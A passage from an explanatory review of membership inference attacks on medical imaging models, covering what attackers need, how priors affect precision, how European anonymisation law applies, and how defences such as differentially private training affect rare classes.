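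Models that generate medical images pose a greater privacy risk than classifiers, because an attacker may be able to recover a training image instead of just recognising one. A classifier that returns a handful of probabilities offers no comparable way to obtain the image. *Extraction* attacks produce many candidate images and use membership inference to find the ones that the model has copied. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents what it describes as the first membership attack designed for medical diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. The attacker measures how accurately the model reconstructs a patient's image. As with classifiers, some images are easy for any model, so the attack corrects for difficulty. It also concentrates on certain levels of detail. It outperformed existing attacks on several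 medical datasets.

Much less evidence exists for foundation models, which developers train on very large collections and then adapt to many tasks. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) write in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that the prevalence and severity of leakage from such models "remain poorly quantified". In one of their hypothetical cases, a user asks an image generator for a generic brain scan and receives a near-copy of a real patient's. The harm grows if the attacker also knows that the training scans came from a particular hospital's tumour clinic and can confirm that the patient was among them.

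The same paper points out that ordinary data breaches are often a simpler way to obtain sensitive information than attacking a model. This matters for how worried a patient should be, though it doesn't reduce the measured leakage. A commentary described in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* warns that stressing the risks of foundation models without offering a way to manage them could create "an atmosphere of reflexive distrust" and hold back useful research. The commentary predates the 2026 audit, whose results let developers focus on managing the risk to a small group of patients, whom they can identify before releasing a model.

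The closest evidence for pathology is Tobaben and colleagues' attack on a classifier of lymph node images. But they adapted a general-purpose image model and attacked only what it had learned during adaptation, so their test cannot show whether a foundation model pre-trained on patients' tissue slides would reveal who those patients were.

Wang and colleagues examined pre-training data, though for electrocardiograms instead of images. Their models learn from recordings without diagnoses, either by matching altered versions of the same recording or by filling in missing sections. An attacker cannot use the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis, so they rely on other outputs, such as the model's error in reconstructing a recording. The attacker can also combine the results from many ten-second sections of one patient's electrocardiograms.

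Leakage was greatest for small or single-institution cohorts and much lower for large, diverse datasets. It was also high when the attacker could see a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent each recording. For models trained by matching altered recordings, the attack on embeddings could reach the maximum score. These results have the same weakness as the attack on the public X-ray models: the non-members came from other datasets, so the embeddings may reflect differences in equipment rather than membership. Even so, a test of diagnostic probabilities alone would miss the risk from embeddings, and a hospital that shares an imaging foundation model for others to build on may also be sharing its embeddings.

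## What would a real attacker need, and how reliable would the answer be?

An outside attacker needs the patient's image, access to the model, and a realistic estimate of the member prior, which is the probability, before the attacker consults the model, that the patient was in the training data. The image is usually the hardest to get. The prior is easy to overlook, but depending on its value, a positive result can be right five times out of six or one time in twenty.

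### What the attacker must already have

The table gives rough judgements for three kinds of attacker.

| Requirement | Employee of the hospital | Health insurer | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image of the patient | Yes | Sometimes, with a claim | Only after a leak or theft |
| The correct diagnosis | Yes | Usually | Rarely |
| The model's probabilities | Usually | If the model is public or on sale | If the model is public or on sale |
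| Similar images or a ready-made reference model | Yes | Yes, for common types of image | Yes, for common types of image |
| A good estimate of the member prior | Yes | Roughly | No |

An employee of the hospital that trained the model has everything the attack requires, but can often look the patient up in the training records instead. The attack is more useful to someone at another organisation that treated the same patient and later bought the classifier.

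An insurer that holds a scan from a claim normally knows the diagnosis too, so it would learn little about the disease from an attack. It could still learn that a customer had attended a particular clinic or joined a drug trial. Someone without the image could not carry out the attack. In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) knew of no publicly reported attack on a machine-learning model in use.

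An attacker needs the image more than the diagnosis. Watson and colleagues tested a score that uses the model's highest probability for any class, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct class. On CIFAR-10, after correction for difficulty, its AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the loss. Reference models aren't necessarily an obstacle either, since Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray classifiers using a third one from the same library.

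### What a positive result means

The share of positive results that are right, called the precision, depends on the member prior π as well as on the attack:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attack correctly flags 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half of 1,000 candidates are members, it flags 25 members and 5 non-members, so 83% of its flags are correct. If one in a hundred of 100,000 candidates is a member, it flags 50 members and 990 non-members, so less than 5% of its flags are correct.

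A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 5 for this attack. The table compares this with LiRA, which identified 8.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% in the original CIFAR-10 experiments, a ratio of 84. The last column shows the ratio an attacker would need for 95% precision.

| Member prior | Precision with a ratio of 5 | Precision with a ratio of 84 | Ratio needed for 95% precision |
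|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 99% | 19 |
| 10% | 36% | 90% | 171 |
| 1% | 5% | 46% | 1,881 |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 2% | about 95,000 |

The prior depends most on what the attacker already knows about a person when the disease cohort is small. If a clinic in a city of a million people trains a model on 200 of its 400 patients with a rare disease, the prior is 50% for someone the attacker knows is one of the 400 and 0.02% for a random resident. The first is 2,500 times the second. If a large hospital in the same city trains a model on 60,000 of the 75,000 people it has X-rayed, the prior is 80% for someone known to have had an X-ray there and 6% for a random resident, a ratio of about 13.

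In a single-disease cohort, the prior is also lowest when the attacker has the most to learn. Every member has the disease, so the prior probability that someone is a member cannot exceed the probability that they have it. If the attacker thinks someone has a 1% chance of having the disease, the prior is at most 1%. If the attacker already knows the diagnosis, the prior can be much higher, but membership no longer reveals the disease.

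A positive result can still be useful when it is probably wrong. If everyone with the disease is in the cohort, a positive result from the attack with a ratio of 5 raises a 1% chance of disease to nearly 5%. An insurer that sets prices according to risk might use that increase even though it doesn't prove that the person has the disease.

### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues re-tested LiRA under conditions closer to those an outside attacker would face. For each experiment, they trained 256 models, each on about half of the images, and used every model in turn as the target. They compared standard training with two alternatives. The first added stronger precautions against overfitting, such as rotating images, changing their colours, combining patches from different pictures and randomly switching off parts of the network. The second used the same precautions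 but started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

In this study, the attacker also could not tune the threshold on the target model, and instead used the median of the thresholds that suited the other 255 models. A tester who knows which images are members can choose the best threshold for the target model, but a real attacker has to estimate one from shadow models. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for an intended false positive rate of 0.001%.

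| Training | Accuracy on unseen images | Test loss divided by training loss | Members found | Average precision, 10% prior | Average precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 71 | 4.0% | 99% | 95% |
| Stronger precautions | 94.1% | 1.9 | 0.22% | 91% | 67% |
| Stronger precautions and pre-training | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.08% | 71% | 49% |

The better-protected models were also more accurate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the threshold tuned on the target, the attack found 10.3% of members without the precautions, 2.7% with them, and 0.5% when pre-training was added. An attacker who adapts by using one standard deviation for all images, instead of a separate one for each, could raise the last two figures to 3.5% and 0.8%.

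With thresholds tuned on the target, precision was 100% at every prior, but this is partly a result of the test's size. Each target had about 25,000 non-members, so one false positive gives a false positive rate of 0.004%, and a limit of 0.001% allows none. With realistic thresholds, some targets produced no false positives and others produced several. For a pre-trained model with a typical detection rate, one false positive cuts the precision at a 1% prior from 100% to less than 20%.

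The average precision therefore makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because a target with a few correct positives counts as much as one with many false ones. For the pre-trained models, the attack reportedly finds 0.084% of members and flags 0.017% of non-members on average. At a 1% prior, pooling all the positives gives a precision of about 5%, compared with the average of 49%. The version that uses one standard deviation for all images does better, at about 30%.

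The attack also flagged different images when the researchers repeated the experiment. They trained the models with stronger precautions 12 times, changing only the random seed. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12, an overlap of 7.6%. This is a strict test, because adding runs can lower the overlap but never raise it. For two runs, the overlap was about 50%.

The ranking of images by vulnerability was more consistent. On average, two runs shared 330 of their 500 highest-ranked images, and most images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed close to it. An image's vulnerability is partly stable, but a single experiment cannot reliably identify which images are above a strict threshold.

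None of the datasets contained medical images, and leakage persisted on some of them. On CIFAR-100, LiRA still identified 2.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% after both the precautions and pre-training. On a German traffic sign dataset, it identified only 0.3% even with standard training, perhaps because those models were almost equally confident about images inside and outside their training data.

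### Five conditions for a serious threat

Three of the same researchers went further. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, propose five conditions that an attack must meet to be a serious threat to privacy:

- Membership must be able to disclose something sensitive.
- The target model's generalization gap must be no more than 10 percentage points.
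- The model's accuracy must be within 5% of the best published result for the task.
- The attack must have a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member.
- The computing cost must be reasonable.

The review applied the last four conditions to 13 attacks, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information met the condition on overfitting, and only 12 of 50 had a competitive model. Sixteen of the 61 met the condition on precision. Eight of the 13 attacks required substantial resources, mostly because they needed two or more additional models. No combination met all four conditions, and the review concludes that the attacks are a weak threat in realistic settings.

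These counts mainly describe how researchers have tested attacks. On CIFAR-10, LiRA met the precision condition but not the competitiveness condition, because the target model was 90% accurate and the best published model was 99.5% accurate. This does not show that LiRA would fail against a better model. The re-evaluation is stronger evidence, because its pre-trained CIFAR-10 models were 97% accurate, enough to count as competitive, and the average precision at a 10% prior was only 71%.

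An attacker can also run RMIA with few resources. The attack on the public chest X-ray models used one ready-made reference model and a single query per image. RMIA is rated as resource-intensive in the review because it can need up to four additional models and many queries per image.

The review's most ambitious argument is its "membership paradox". If the training data cover an entire population, everyone already knows who the members are. If they don't, the attacker can't be certain of a confidential detail, because someone outside the training set might match everything the attacker knows about the target. This argument works for a table with a few common attributes, such as age and postcode, but poorly for X-rays, because two patients' images are almost never identical. The argument also fails for a patient in a single-disease cohort, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Jebreel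 and colleagues discuss such cohorts, and accept that less certain inferences can give an attacker leads to investigate.

### Average risk and individual risk

However, averages can hide exposed individuals, as Knolle and colleagues found when they scored each patient separately. The critical review also acknowledges that some records remain vulnerable in models that do not overfit. The LiRA re-evaluation and the patient-level audit disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. The re-evaluation measures how often an attacker is right when applying one threshold to everyone. The audit measures how much a model's confidence on one patient's image differs depending on whether the model trained on that image.

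The prior matters for exposed patients too. For a patient with an attack AUC of 0.95, under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a true positive rate of 22%. The ratio of true to false positive rates is 220, so a positive result is right 96% of the time at a prior of 10% and 69% of the time at a prior of 1%. For a patient whose image barely affects the model, the ratio is close to 1 and a positive result barely changes the prior. Attackers have to train models with and without a patient's image to know how exposed that patient is.

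The re-evaluation's results on reproducibility also apply to audits. If medical images behave like CIFAR-10, a hospital that audits a model once and protects the 1% of patients with the highest scores would miss about a third of the patients a second audit would put in that group. Repeating the audit, or protecting a larger group, would reduce the problem.

### When the attack recognises the hospital

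An attack can also appear to work without detecting whether any individual patient was in the training data. Suppose a classifier trained at hospital A returns a high confidence for 60% of X-rays from A, whether or not it trained on them, but for only 40% of X-rays from hospital B, whose scanners produce darker images. A tester who takes members from A and non-members from B will measure a membership advantage of 0.20, but would measure zero if both came from A. The same thing can happen within one hospital if it replaces a scanner after collecting the training data and the tester uses newer images as non-members.

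Humphries and colleagues tested this on tabular data. In one experiment, they used heart disease records from four hospitals, training on each hospital's patients in turn and taking non-members from the other three. The attack did much better than when they mixed the records before choosing members. In a larger test on Texas hospital stays, they trained on one health region and took non-members from the others, and the attack improved less.

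Another of their experiments shows that memorization need not be the cause. They trained models to predict income from census data, using mostly men or mostly women, and tested the attack using non-members who were half men and half women. The models were about as accurate on their training data as on unseen people with the same mix of sexes, so their owners would have seen little sign of overfitting. Yet the attack's success depended heavily on the mix in the training data. When all the members were men, the attack's advantage was negative, because women's incomes were easier to predict and the attack classified easy cases as members.

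Differential privacy did not reliably prevent this kind of success, because a model can learn the typical features of a hospital's patients without relying on any one record. Humphries and colleagues conclude that standard tests underestimate the risk. As with the attack on the public chest X-ray models, this conclusion holds only if the attacker does not already know which hospital a record came from. The false positive rate and the prior must also refer to the same group, so an attacker cannot combine a false positive rate measured on patients from another city with a prior for the local hospital's patients.

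### How much skill the attack takes

AI agents can now do some of the technical work. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave three language models a trained clinical model, its patient data and written instructions for four security tests. One test was a membership inference attack with four shadow models. The instructions included pseudocode but no working code, and each agent had to write the programs, run them and report the results without help.

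Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs with full marks, at an average cost of about $0.67 and $0.44 per run, respectively. GPT-4o, an older model, completed 11 of 18. Its failures included stopping before writing the report and making an arithmetic error when combining the scores.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the agents can carry out a successful membership attack. In all six versions of the task, the correct finding was that the attack barely worked, with an accuracy of at most 52%. The marking scheme allowed small deviations, so an agent whose faulty attack guessed at random would have received full marks for that part. The target models used tables of measurements, not images, and the agents were told which patients were members, which an auditor would know but an outsider would not.

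Even so, the agents turned written descriptions into working security tests for less than a dollar, and stronger models are now available. A lack of programming skill is therefore unlikely to stop an attacker for long. Getting the patient's image and finding suitable reference data remain harder.

### When is a model anonymous in law?

European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a hospital that wants to share a classifier freely has reason to argue that the model is anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the training patients directly from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. This must hold "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough if a few patients are exposed.

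The opinion lists membership inference among the attacks that developers might test, but sets no maximum success rate. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a hospital's employees can use. They should also look for records of who tested the model, how, and with what results. If a regulator cannot confirm from the records that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

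Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each could realistically do with them. Data count as anonymous if no relevant party can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. Data that fail one of these criteria need further analysis but are not automatically considered personal. The draft was open for public consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

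Parts of the draft support each side of the research debate. Its criteria include the attacker's costs and whether an attack's answer is precise and reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently, so precision and the member prior are relevant. But a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, though not necessarily equally well. If it fails for some people, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately. A hospital cannot easily separate a trained network into parts, so a few clearly exposed patients could make the entire model count as personal data.

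In the draft, the EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify patients, because motives are hard to assess and can change. It lists rogue employees, unethical companies and cybercriminals among the possible attackers. A company that lacks the skill may be able to hire someone who has it. A licence that forbids attacks on the model does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment because identification tends to become easier over time. A model that is anonymous when a hospital releases it may not remain so.

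## Which defences reduce the risk, and what do they cost rare classes?

Differentially private training is the only defence in this section that puts a proven limit on membership inference, but it usually reduces accuracy most for small classes. Ordinary precautions against overfitting sacrifice much less accuracy, but they mainly protect patients whose images resemble many others.

### Precautions against overfitting

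Developers can narrow the generalization gap in several ways. Early stopping ends training once performance on held-out images stops improving. Augmentation trains the model on shifted, rotated or mirrored copies, so it rarely gets exactly the same image twice. Weight decay penalizes large parameter values, dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and a smaller network has less capacity to memorize individual images.

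Gardikis (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Threats in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)*, tested dropout and early stopping together on three collections of 28 × 28 pixel medical images. The attack used the model's confidence and did not correct for images that are easy to classify.

| Images | Accuracy on unseen images, before and after | Generalization gap in points, before and after | Attack AUC, before and after |
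|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal cross-sections (OCTMNIST) | 92.9%, 92.2% | 6.9, 2.5 | 0.55, 0.51 |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 89.4%, 89.6% | 10.6, 9.9 | 0.68, 0.61 |
| Retinal photographs (RetinaMNIST) | 51.8%, 49.0% | 41.0, 42.0 | 0.79, 0.65 |

The precautions reduced accuracy only slightly, but they protected the retinal photographs less than the reported attack AUC of 0.65 suggests. The gap between training and test accuracy on those images did not narrow. An attacker who only checks whether the diagnosis is right has a membership advantage of 0.42 against the regularized model, which corresponds to an AUC of (1 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.71. The confidence attack behind the 0.65 figure therefore missed evidence that this simpler attack would have used.

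Paul, Cao and colleagues (2021) tested a stronger precaution in *Defending Medical Image Diagnostics against Privacy Attacks using Generative Methods*. They trained a classifier for diabetic retinopathy on blends of two photographs and their labels, and pushed its average outputs on training and validation images to be the same. The classifier's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.5%, while the success of the attack that checks the diagnosis fell from 62.7% to 59.2%. An attack using a loss threshold taken from a similar shadow model fell much further, from 66.6% to 50.1%. The simpler attack still worked, so the model was still leaking, and the threshold probably no longer suited it.

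These methods do less for unusual patients. A model can classify a typical X-ray without memorizing its details because hundreds of others resemble it, but by Feldman's argument it may have to memorize an X-ray that is the only one of its kind. Developers also choose how strongly to apply these methods by measuring accuracy on held-out images, so the resulting model can still memorize rare cases. Knolle and colleagues used such methods and still found patients with near-perfect attack scores. Stopping training earlier than accuracy alone would justify may protect these patients. It gave such protection in Long and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, though it slightly reduced accuracy.

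### How differentially private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes the ordinary training loop so that no single image can have much influence on an update:

1. The program draws a batch, giving every training image the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each image in the batch. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that image.
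3. It clips each gradient g to a maximum length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g‖). A gradient eight times too long shrinks to an eighth of its length, and a short one stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where the developer chooses σ.
5. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the parameters.
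6. A program called a privacy accountant tracks epsilon, and training stops when epsilon reaches the chosen limit.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one image changes the total by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Epsilon grows with the number of updates and the share of the dataset in each batch, and shrinks as σ increases.

Developers sometimes keep an intermediate version of the model and report only the epsilon spent up to that point, as Gardikis did. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* that this understates epsilon. If the developer picks the best version after training ends, the epsilon for the whole run applies.

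The total noise also grows with the number of parameters the developer trains. For a batch of 1,000 images with C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise in each parameter after step 5 has a standard deviation of 0.001, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1. Across the 49.5 million parameters of the network that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used, the noise has a length of about 7. If the developer trains only the last layer, which has 3,845 parameters, that length falls to about 0.06. Training a large network can still work, because the noise points in a new random direction at every update while the useful part of the gradient is more consistent.

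### Why small classes lose the most

Clipping can bias a model toward the larger class. Suppose a model gives every X-ray the same probability p of pneumonia and is trained on batches of 900 normal X-rays and 100 with pneumonia. Without clipping, each normal X-ray pulls p down with a gradient of length p, and each pneumonia X-ray pulls it up with a gradient of length 1 − p. These pulls balance when 900p = 100(1 − p), so p settles at the true rate of 10%.

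Suppose the clipping threshold C is 0.3. The normal X-rays' gradients are too short to be clipped, but the pneumonia gradients shrink from 0.9 to 0.3. The two classes now balance when 900p = 100 × 0.3, so the predicted probability of pneumonia, p, falls to 3.3%. A real network can tell X-rays apart, but clipping has the same effect whenever the network makes larger errors on the smaller class.

Class weighting may not correct this. Weighting pneumonia errors by nine would normally move p to 50%. But if the developer applies the weights before clipping, as Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend to preserve the guarantee, clipping still shortens the longer gradients to 0.3 and p remains at 3.3%. Weighting after clipping would work, but one pneumonia X-ray could then change the total by 9C, so the same guarantee would require nine times as much noise. Undersampling to 100 X-rays of each class restores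 the balance because clipping then affects both classes equally.

A simpler remedy is to lower the decision threshold after training. This helps only if the model still ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The differential privacy guarantee still holds, because it covers anything a developer does with the finished model without using more patient data.

Noise is the harder problem, because it is equally large however few images a class has. A class with 25 images can contribute at most a hundredth as much to the total gradient as one with 2,500. Rosenblatt and colleagues work this out for a classifier that takes one measurement and places its threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. With n₀ records in the larger class and n₁ in the smaller, their bound on the error in the threshold has two parts, which can be rewritten as

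ordinary sampling error ∝ √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

error from privacy noise ∝ (1/ε) × √(1/n₀² + 1/n₁²)

Squaring the class sizes makes the smaller class dominate the second part. Rosenblatt and colleagues note that the privacy error grows in proportion to the class ratio and is lowest when the classes are equal. That holds if the larger class stays the same size and the smaller one grows. With 9,000 normal X-rays, increasing the pneumonia X-rays from 1,000 to 9,000 would cut the privacy error by a factor of 6.4. Discarding 8,000 normal X-rays instead would raise the privacy error by 41% and the sampling error by 34%.

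Undersampling under differential privacy therefore corrects the model's bias toward the larger class but makes the model noisier overall. It also strengthens the privacy guarantee for patients in the normal class, as calculated earlier.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also compared methods on eight tables in which the larger class was 8.6 to 130 times the size of the smaller. A neural network with class weights did well without privacy but came last on nearly every measure when trained with DP-SGD. In a separate two-dimensional example with 10% of records in the smaller class, the private network assigned every record to the larger class. The team chose not to tune the private models, so a developer who did might get better results. The best method built a differentially private description of the data, generated equal numbers of artificial records for each class, and trained an ordinary model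 on them. It works only for tables with few columns, so it is of little use for X-rays.

### The measured cost in medical imaging

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, trained models from scratch on three tasks at several levels of epsilon. The first two tasks were to classify images from RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images, and HAM10000, which has 10,015 skin images. The team divided the skin images into 1,954 that call for immediate treatment and 8,061 that do not. For both tasks, the table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier. The third task was to outline the liver and any tumours on CT scans. For this task, the table gives the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps with the correct one.

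| Epsilon | RadImageNet | HAM10000 | Liver outline (Dice) | Tumour outline (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 15.6% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| 32 for RadImageNet, 20 for the others | 70.0% | 42.8% | 79.1% | 5.6% |
| 10¹² for RadImageNet, 10⁹ for the others | 70.8% | 52.0% | 91.2% | 29.7% |
| No protection | 71.8% | 51.7% | 91.6% | 28.4% |

At an epsilon of 1, the RadImageNet model kept 90% of its score and the skin model kept 30%. Small datasets need more noise because a batch of a given size contains a larger share of the images and because training often takes more passes through the data. The skin images are also imbalanced, so it is unclear how much of the drop in score comes from the class ratio. However, when Ziller and colleagues searched for the best settings on HAM10000, they chose a class-weighted loss for ordinary training and an unweighted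 one for private training, which fits the clipping example.

Ziller and colleagues conclude that training without any differential privacy is negligent, because even an epsilon of a billion stopped their reconstruction attacks with almost no loss of performance. That conclusion does not extend to membership inference, against which such a large epsilon guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that stricter limits remain relevant there, but consider the attack of "very low practical relevance" because the attacker must already have the image. Two of the colleagues, Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis, later co-wrote the patient-level audit with Knolle, in which they take the attack much more seriously.

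The review *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, by Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), covers 74 studies and shows a similar contrast. In one study of chest X-rays, the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 at an epsilon of 7.9 and to 0.84 at an epsilon of 0.5. In a study of skin images, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at an epsilon of 10 and to 43% at an epsilon of 3. Most of the 74 studies did not report results for subgroups of patients.

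In the newest large experiment, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained networks on five chest X-ray collections, with 591,884 images in total, to recognise four common conditions and "no finding". They compared random starting parameters with four kinds of pre-training, and the choice made a large difference. The last column gives the diagnostic AUC for the sex or age group that did worst, most often patients aged 70 or over.

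| Pre-training | AUC without protection | AUC at an epsilon of 1 | AUC at an epsilon of 1, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays, without it | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Pre-training on chest X-rays made a large difference to private models but little to ordinary ones. A network that can already recognise the conditions needs only small changes, which the noise added for privacy disturbs less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a few added parameters instead of the whole network, roughly halved the remaining loss on the two collections where the team tried it.

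In the last row of the table, the privacy guarantee does not cover the patients whose X-rays were used in pre-training. The guarantee in the row above does cover them, with an epsilon of about 8, but performance is another five percentage points lower. A hospital that downloads a medical model for private training should therefore ask how its developers trained it.

The experiment also does not answer the question about rare diseases, because all five labels are common, every model used class weights, and the team did not run membership inference attacks. Pre-training on chest X-rays should help less with a disease that rarely appears in them. The evidence on small datasets and rare classes is evidence against Kaissis's statement, in TUM's announcement of the 2026 audit, that differential privacy makes small modifications that "do not affect the model's calculations".

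Weak differential privacy can still reduce average leakage by preventing overfitting. In Gardikis's tests on the retinal photographs, an epsilon of 155 lowered the attack AUC from 0.79 to 0.50. Accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on the training images but rose from 52% to 55% on unseen ones. An epsilon that large does not rule out near-perfect attacks on a few patients.

### Protecting patients instead of images

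DP-SGD clips each image's gradient separately, so a patient's privacy guarantee weakens with each additional image they contribute. Both Ziller and colleagues and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to single images. The datasets in the 2026 experiment average 2.7 frontal X-rays per patient (CheXpert) and 3.6 (ChestX-ray14). The guarantee is often weakest for people with serious or chronic illnesses, who tend to have the most scans and the most to keep private.

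To protect patients, the program has to draw patients instead of images in step 1, then combine the gradients from all of a patient's images and clip the result to C. This requires patient identifiers, which some public collections lack, and software that can group images by patient. The widely used Opacus library instead samples and clips single training examples.

Clipping by patient also weakens the useful signal. EMBED has about 18 mammograms per woman, so clipping this way could reduce the total gradient by a factor of up to 18 while the noise stays the same. A developer can instead keep at most two images per patient. This limits the patient's epsilon to twice the figure for one image but discards data from the patients with the longest histories.

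### Returning a diagnosis without probabilities

A hospital can also make the model return only its diagnosis. LiRA and RMIA then no longer work, because they need confidence scores, but an attacker can still guess membership from whether the diagnosis is right. Against Paul and colleagues' unprotected retinal classifier, this simpler attack was 62.7% accurate, compared with 64.3% or 66.6% for a loss threshold, depending on how much the attacker knew about the training. Hiding the probabilities would therefore have lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most four percentage points. MemGuard, a defence that slightly alters the probabilities without changing the diagnosis, did not change the simpler attack's accuracy.

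An attacker who receives only labels can also approximate the missing probabilities. Gardikis had a target model label thousands of tissue images, trained a second model on those labels, and used its loss as the attack score. The attack's AUC was 0.65. Dropout made no difference, while differential privacy reduced the AUC to between 0.51 and 0.53. The target had trained on only 900 images for 200 passes, to encourage overfitting, so the attack would probably do worse against a well-trained classifier.

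Returning only the label hurts clinicians more than it hurts the attacker. A radiologist would treat a 51% chance of pneumonia differently from a 99% chance, but both produce the same label. Without probabilities, a hospital also cannot change the decision threshold, correct for undersampling or put the most urgent X-rays first. Rounding probabilities to the nearest 10% is a compromise that hides the difference between 99% and 99.9%, which LiRA can exploit, but not the difference between 20% and 70% that memorizing an unusual X-ray might cause.

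### Training on synthetic images

Paul and colleagues proposed that hospitals share artificial images instead of real ones. They trained an image generator on 10,000 retinal photographs, discarded any output that was too close to a real photograph, and trained the classifier on the rest. The accuracy of every attack fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 73.2% to 68.8%, but rose to 73.3% when the team trained it on blended images. When they added real photographs back to the training data, attack accuracy rose roughly in line with the proportion of real photographs.

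The result is less reassuring than it looks. The rule for discarding images compared them pixel by pixel, so a brighter copy of a patient's retina could pass. The attacks were simple and measured average leakage, so they would miss a few patients whose images the generator had copied. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because about three quarters of the photographs in the public collection show no retinopathy. If the random sample had the same mix, a model that always predicted "no retinopathy" would have done about as well. The paper gives no results by grade, and a generator that rarely produces severe cases would harm the patients who most need a diagnosis.

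Later work casts doubt on the claim that synthetic data protects privacy without a formal guarantee. Researchers have extracted training images from generators, and Ganev and colleagues reconstructed real patients' records from SMOTE's synthetic ones. Differential privacy can protect the generator but lowers image quality. In one study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, a generator of heart MRI scans had an error score (lower is better) of 15.4 without protection, 26.8 at an epsilon of 10 and 29.8 at an epsilon of 1.

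### Controlling access to the model

TUM also recommends strict control over who can use a model. A hospital can keep the model file on its own servers, require users to log in, and record their queries. This prevents strangers from attacking the model and makes it harder to test thousands of people at once. However, a limit on queries does little to protect a single patient, because the attack on the public chest X-ray models needed only one query per image. It also does not stop an employee with legitimate access. A hospital cannot impose these controls once it has published the model file.

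Federated learning controls access to the images. Each hospital trains on its own patients' images and sends only parameter updates to a central server, which combines them into one model. The finished model can still memorize a patient at any of the hospitals, so someone who queries it can run the same attacks.

The updates can reveal even more. Ziller and colleagues simulated a malicious server that chose the network's design and had hospitals process one image at a time. Without added noise, the server reconstructed nearly every image. With a normal batch of 3,328 images, it recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images. Cryptographic methods can hide each hospital's updates from the server, but only differential privacy limits what the combined model reveals about a patient.

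### What to test before release

A developer choosing between class ratios should train a model at each ratio and run a membership inference attack on it. For the collection with 9,000 normal X-rays and 1,000 with pneumonia, the candidates might be normal-to-pneumonia ratios of 9:1, 3:1 and 1:1, each with and without class weights. The developer should test every model's diagnostic performance on the same unseen patients, with diagnoses in their usual proportions, and report the attack results separately for each diagnosis.

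Measuring the risk to each patient takes many models trained with that patient's data and many trained without it. If each of 200 models is trained on a different random half of the patients, undersampled to one in nine normal X-rays, only about 11 models include any given normal patient. It is better to choose the undersampled set once and train each model on a random half of it, so that about 100 models include each patient in the set. Halving the data probably raises the measured risk somewhat, but it does so at every class ratio.

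For each diagnosis, the developer can then report how many patients have an attack AUC above 0.95 and what share of members the attack identifies at a low false positive rate. The report should also give the number of non-members used to estimate that rate, because an attack that flags none of 1,000 non-members could still have a true false positive rate as high as 0.3%.

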